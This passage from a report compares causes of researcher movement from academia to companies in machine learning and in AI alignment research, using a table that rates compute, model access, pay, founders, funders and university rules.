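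Outside researchers cannot buy access to a model that a company has not released. The Rundown AI notes that the mathematical results OpenAI published in October came from an internal model. An alignment researcher at an institute may therefore have fewer and weaker agents than a researcher at OpenAI. If agents become good at alignment research, the companies' share of the work could rise sharply even if their share of the researchers stays the same.

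### The causes compared

Too few transfers are known to measure each cause separately, so the ratings below are judgements. "Strong" means a cause fits the dates and has good supporting evidence. "Weak" means it fits only part of the record or the data are poor. "Absent" means there is no sign of it.

| Cause | Machine learning | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Strong in the 2010s, when universities could not keep up with the largest models. Absent before 2010, although PhDs were already moving | Absent until about 2019, because theory and early experiments cost little. Weak since, because most new posts are outside companies |
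| Access to leading models | Weak. The hiring began while the best methods and data were still public | Absent in 2016. Strong since 2020 for experimental work, and a stated reason for founding Anthropic and for Hubinger's move |
| Pay | Strong. The gap at the top grew fivefold from 2001 to 2021, and people who moved earned much more | Weak. Nobody has published comparable pay, and several researchers left for non-profits |
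| Wish to influence AI developers | Absent. None of the main studies gives it as a cause | Strong. It fits both the arrivals and the departures of 2026, though it rests on people's own accounts |
| Safety-minded founders | Absent. Google, Facebook, Baidu and Uber hired without them | Strong for where teams formed, weak for when. DeepMind waited about six years, and xAI has almost no team |
| Funders' choices | Weak. Public research money was small beside company budgets, but PhDs were moving before that gap opened | Weak. Open Philanthropy paid for both sides, and neither institute shrank for lack of money |
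| University rules | Weak. Tight university budgets made it hard to match company offers, which is mainly a matter of pay | Strong at FHI, absent elsewhere. CHAI lasted inside a university, and MIRI shrank outside one |
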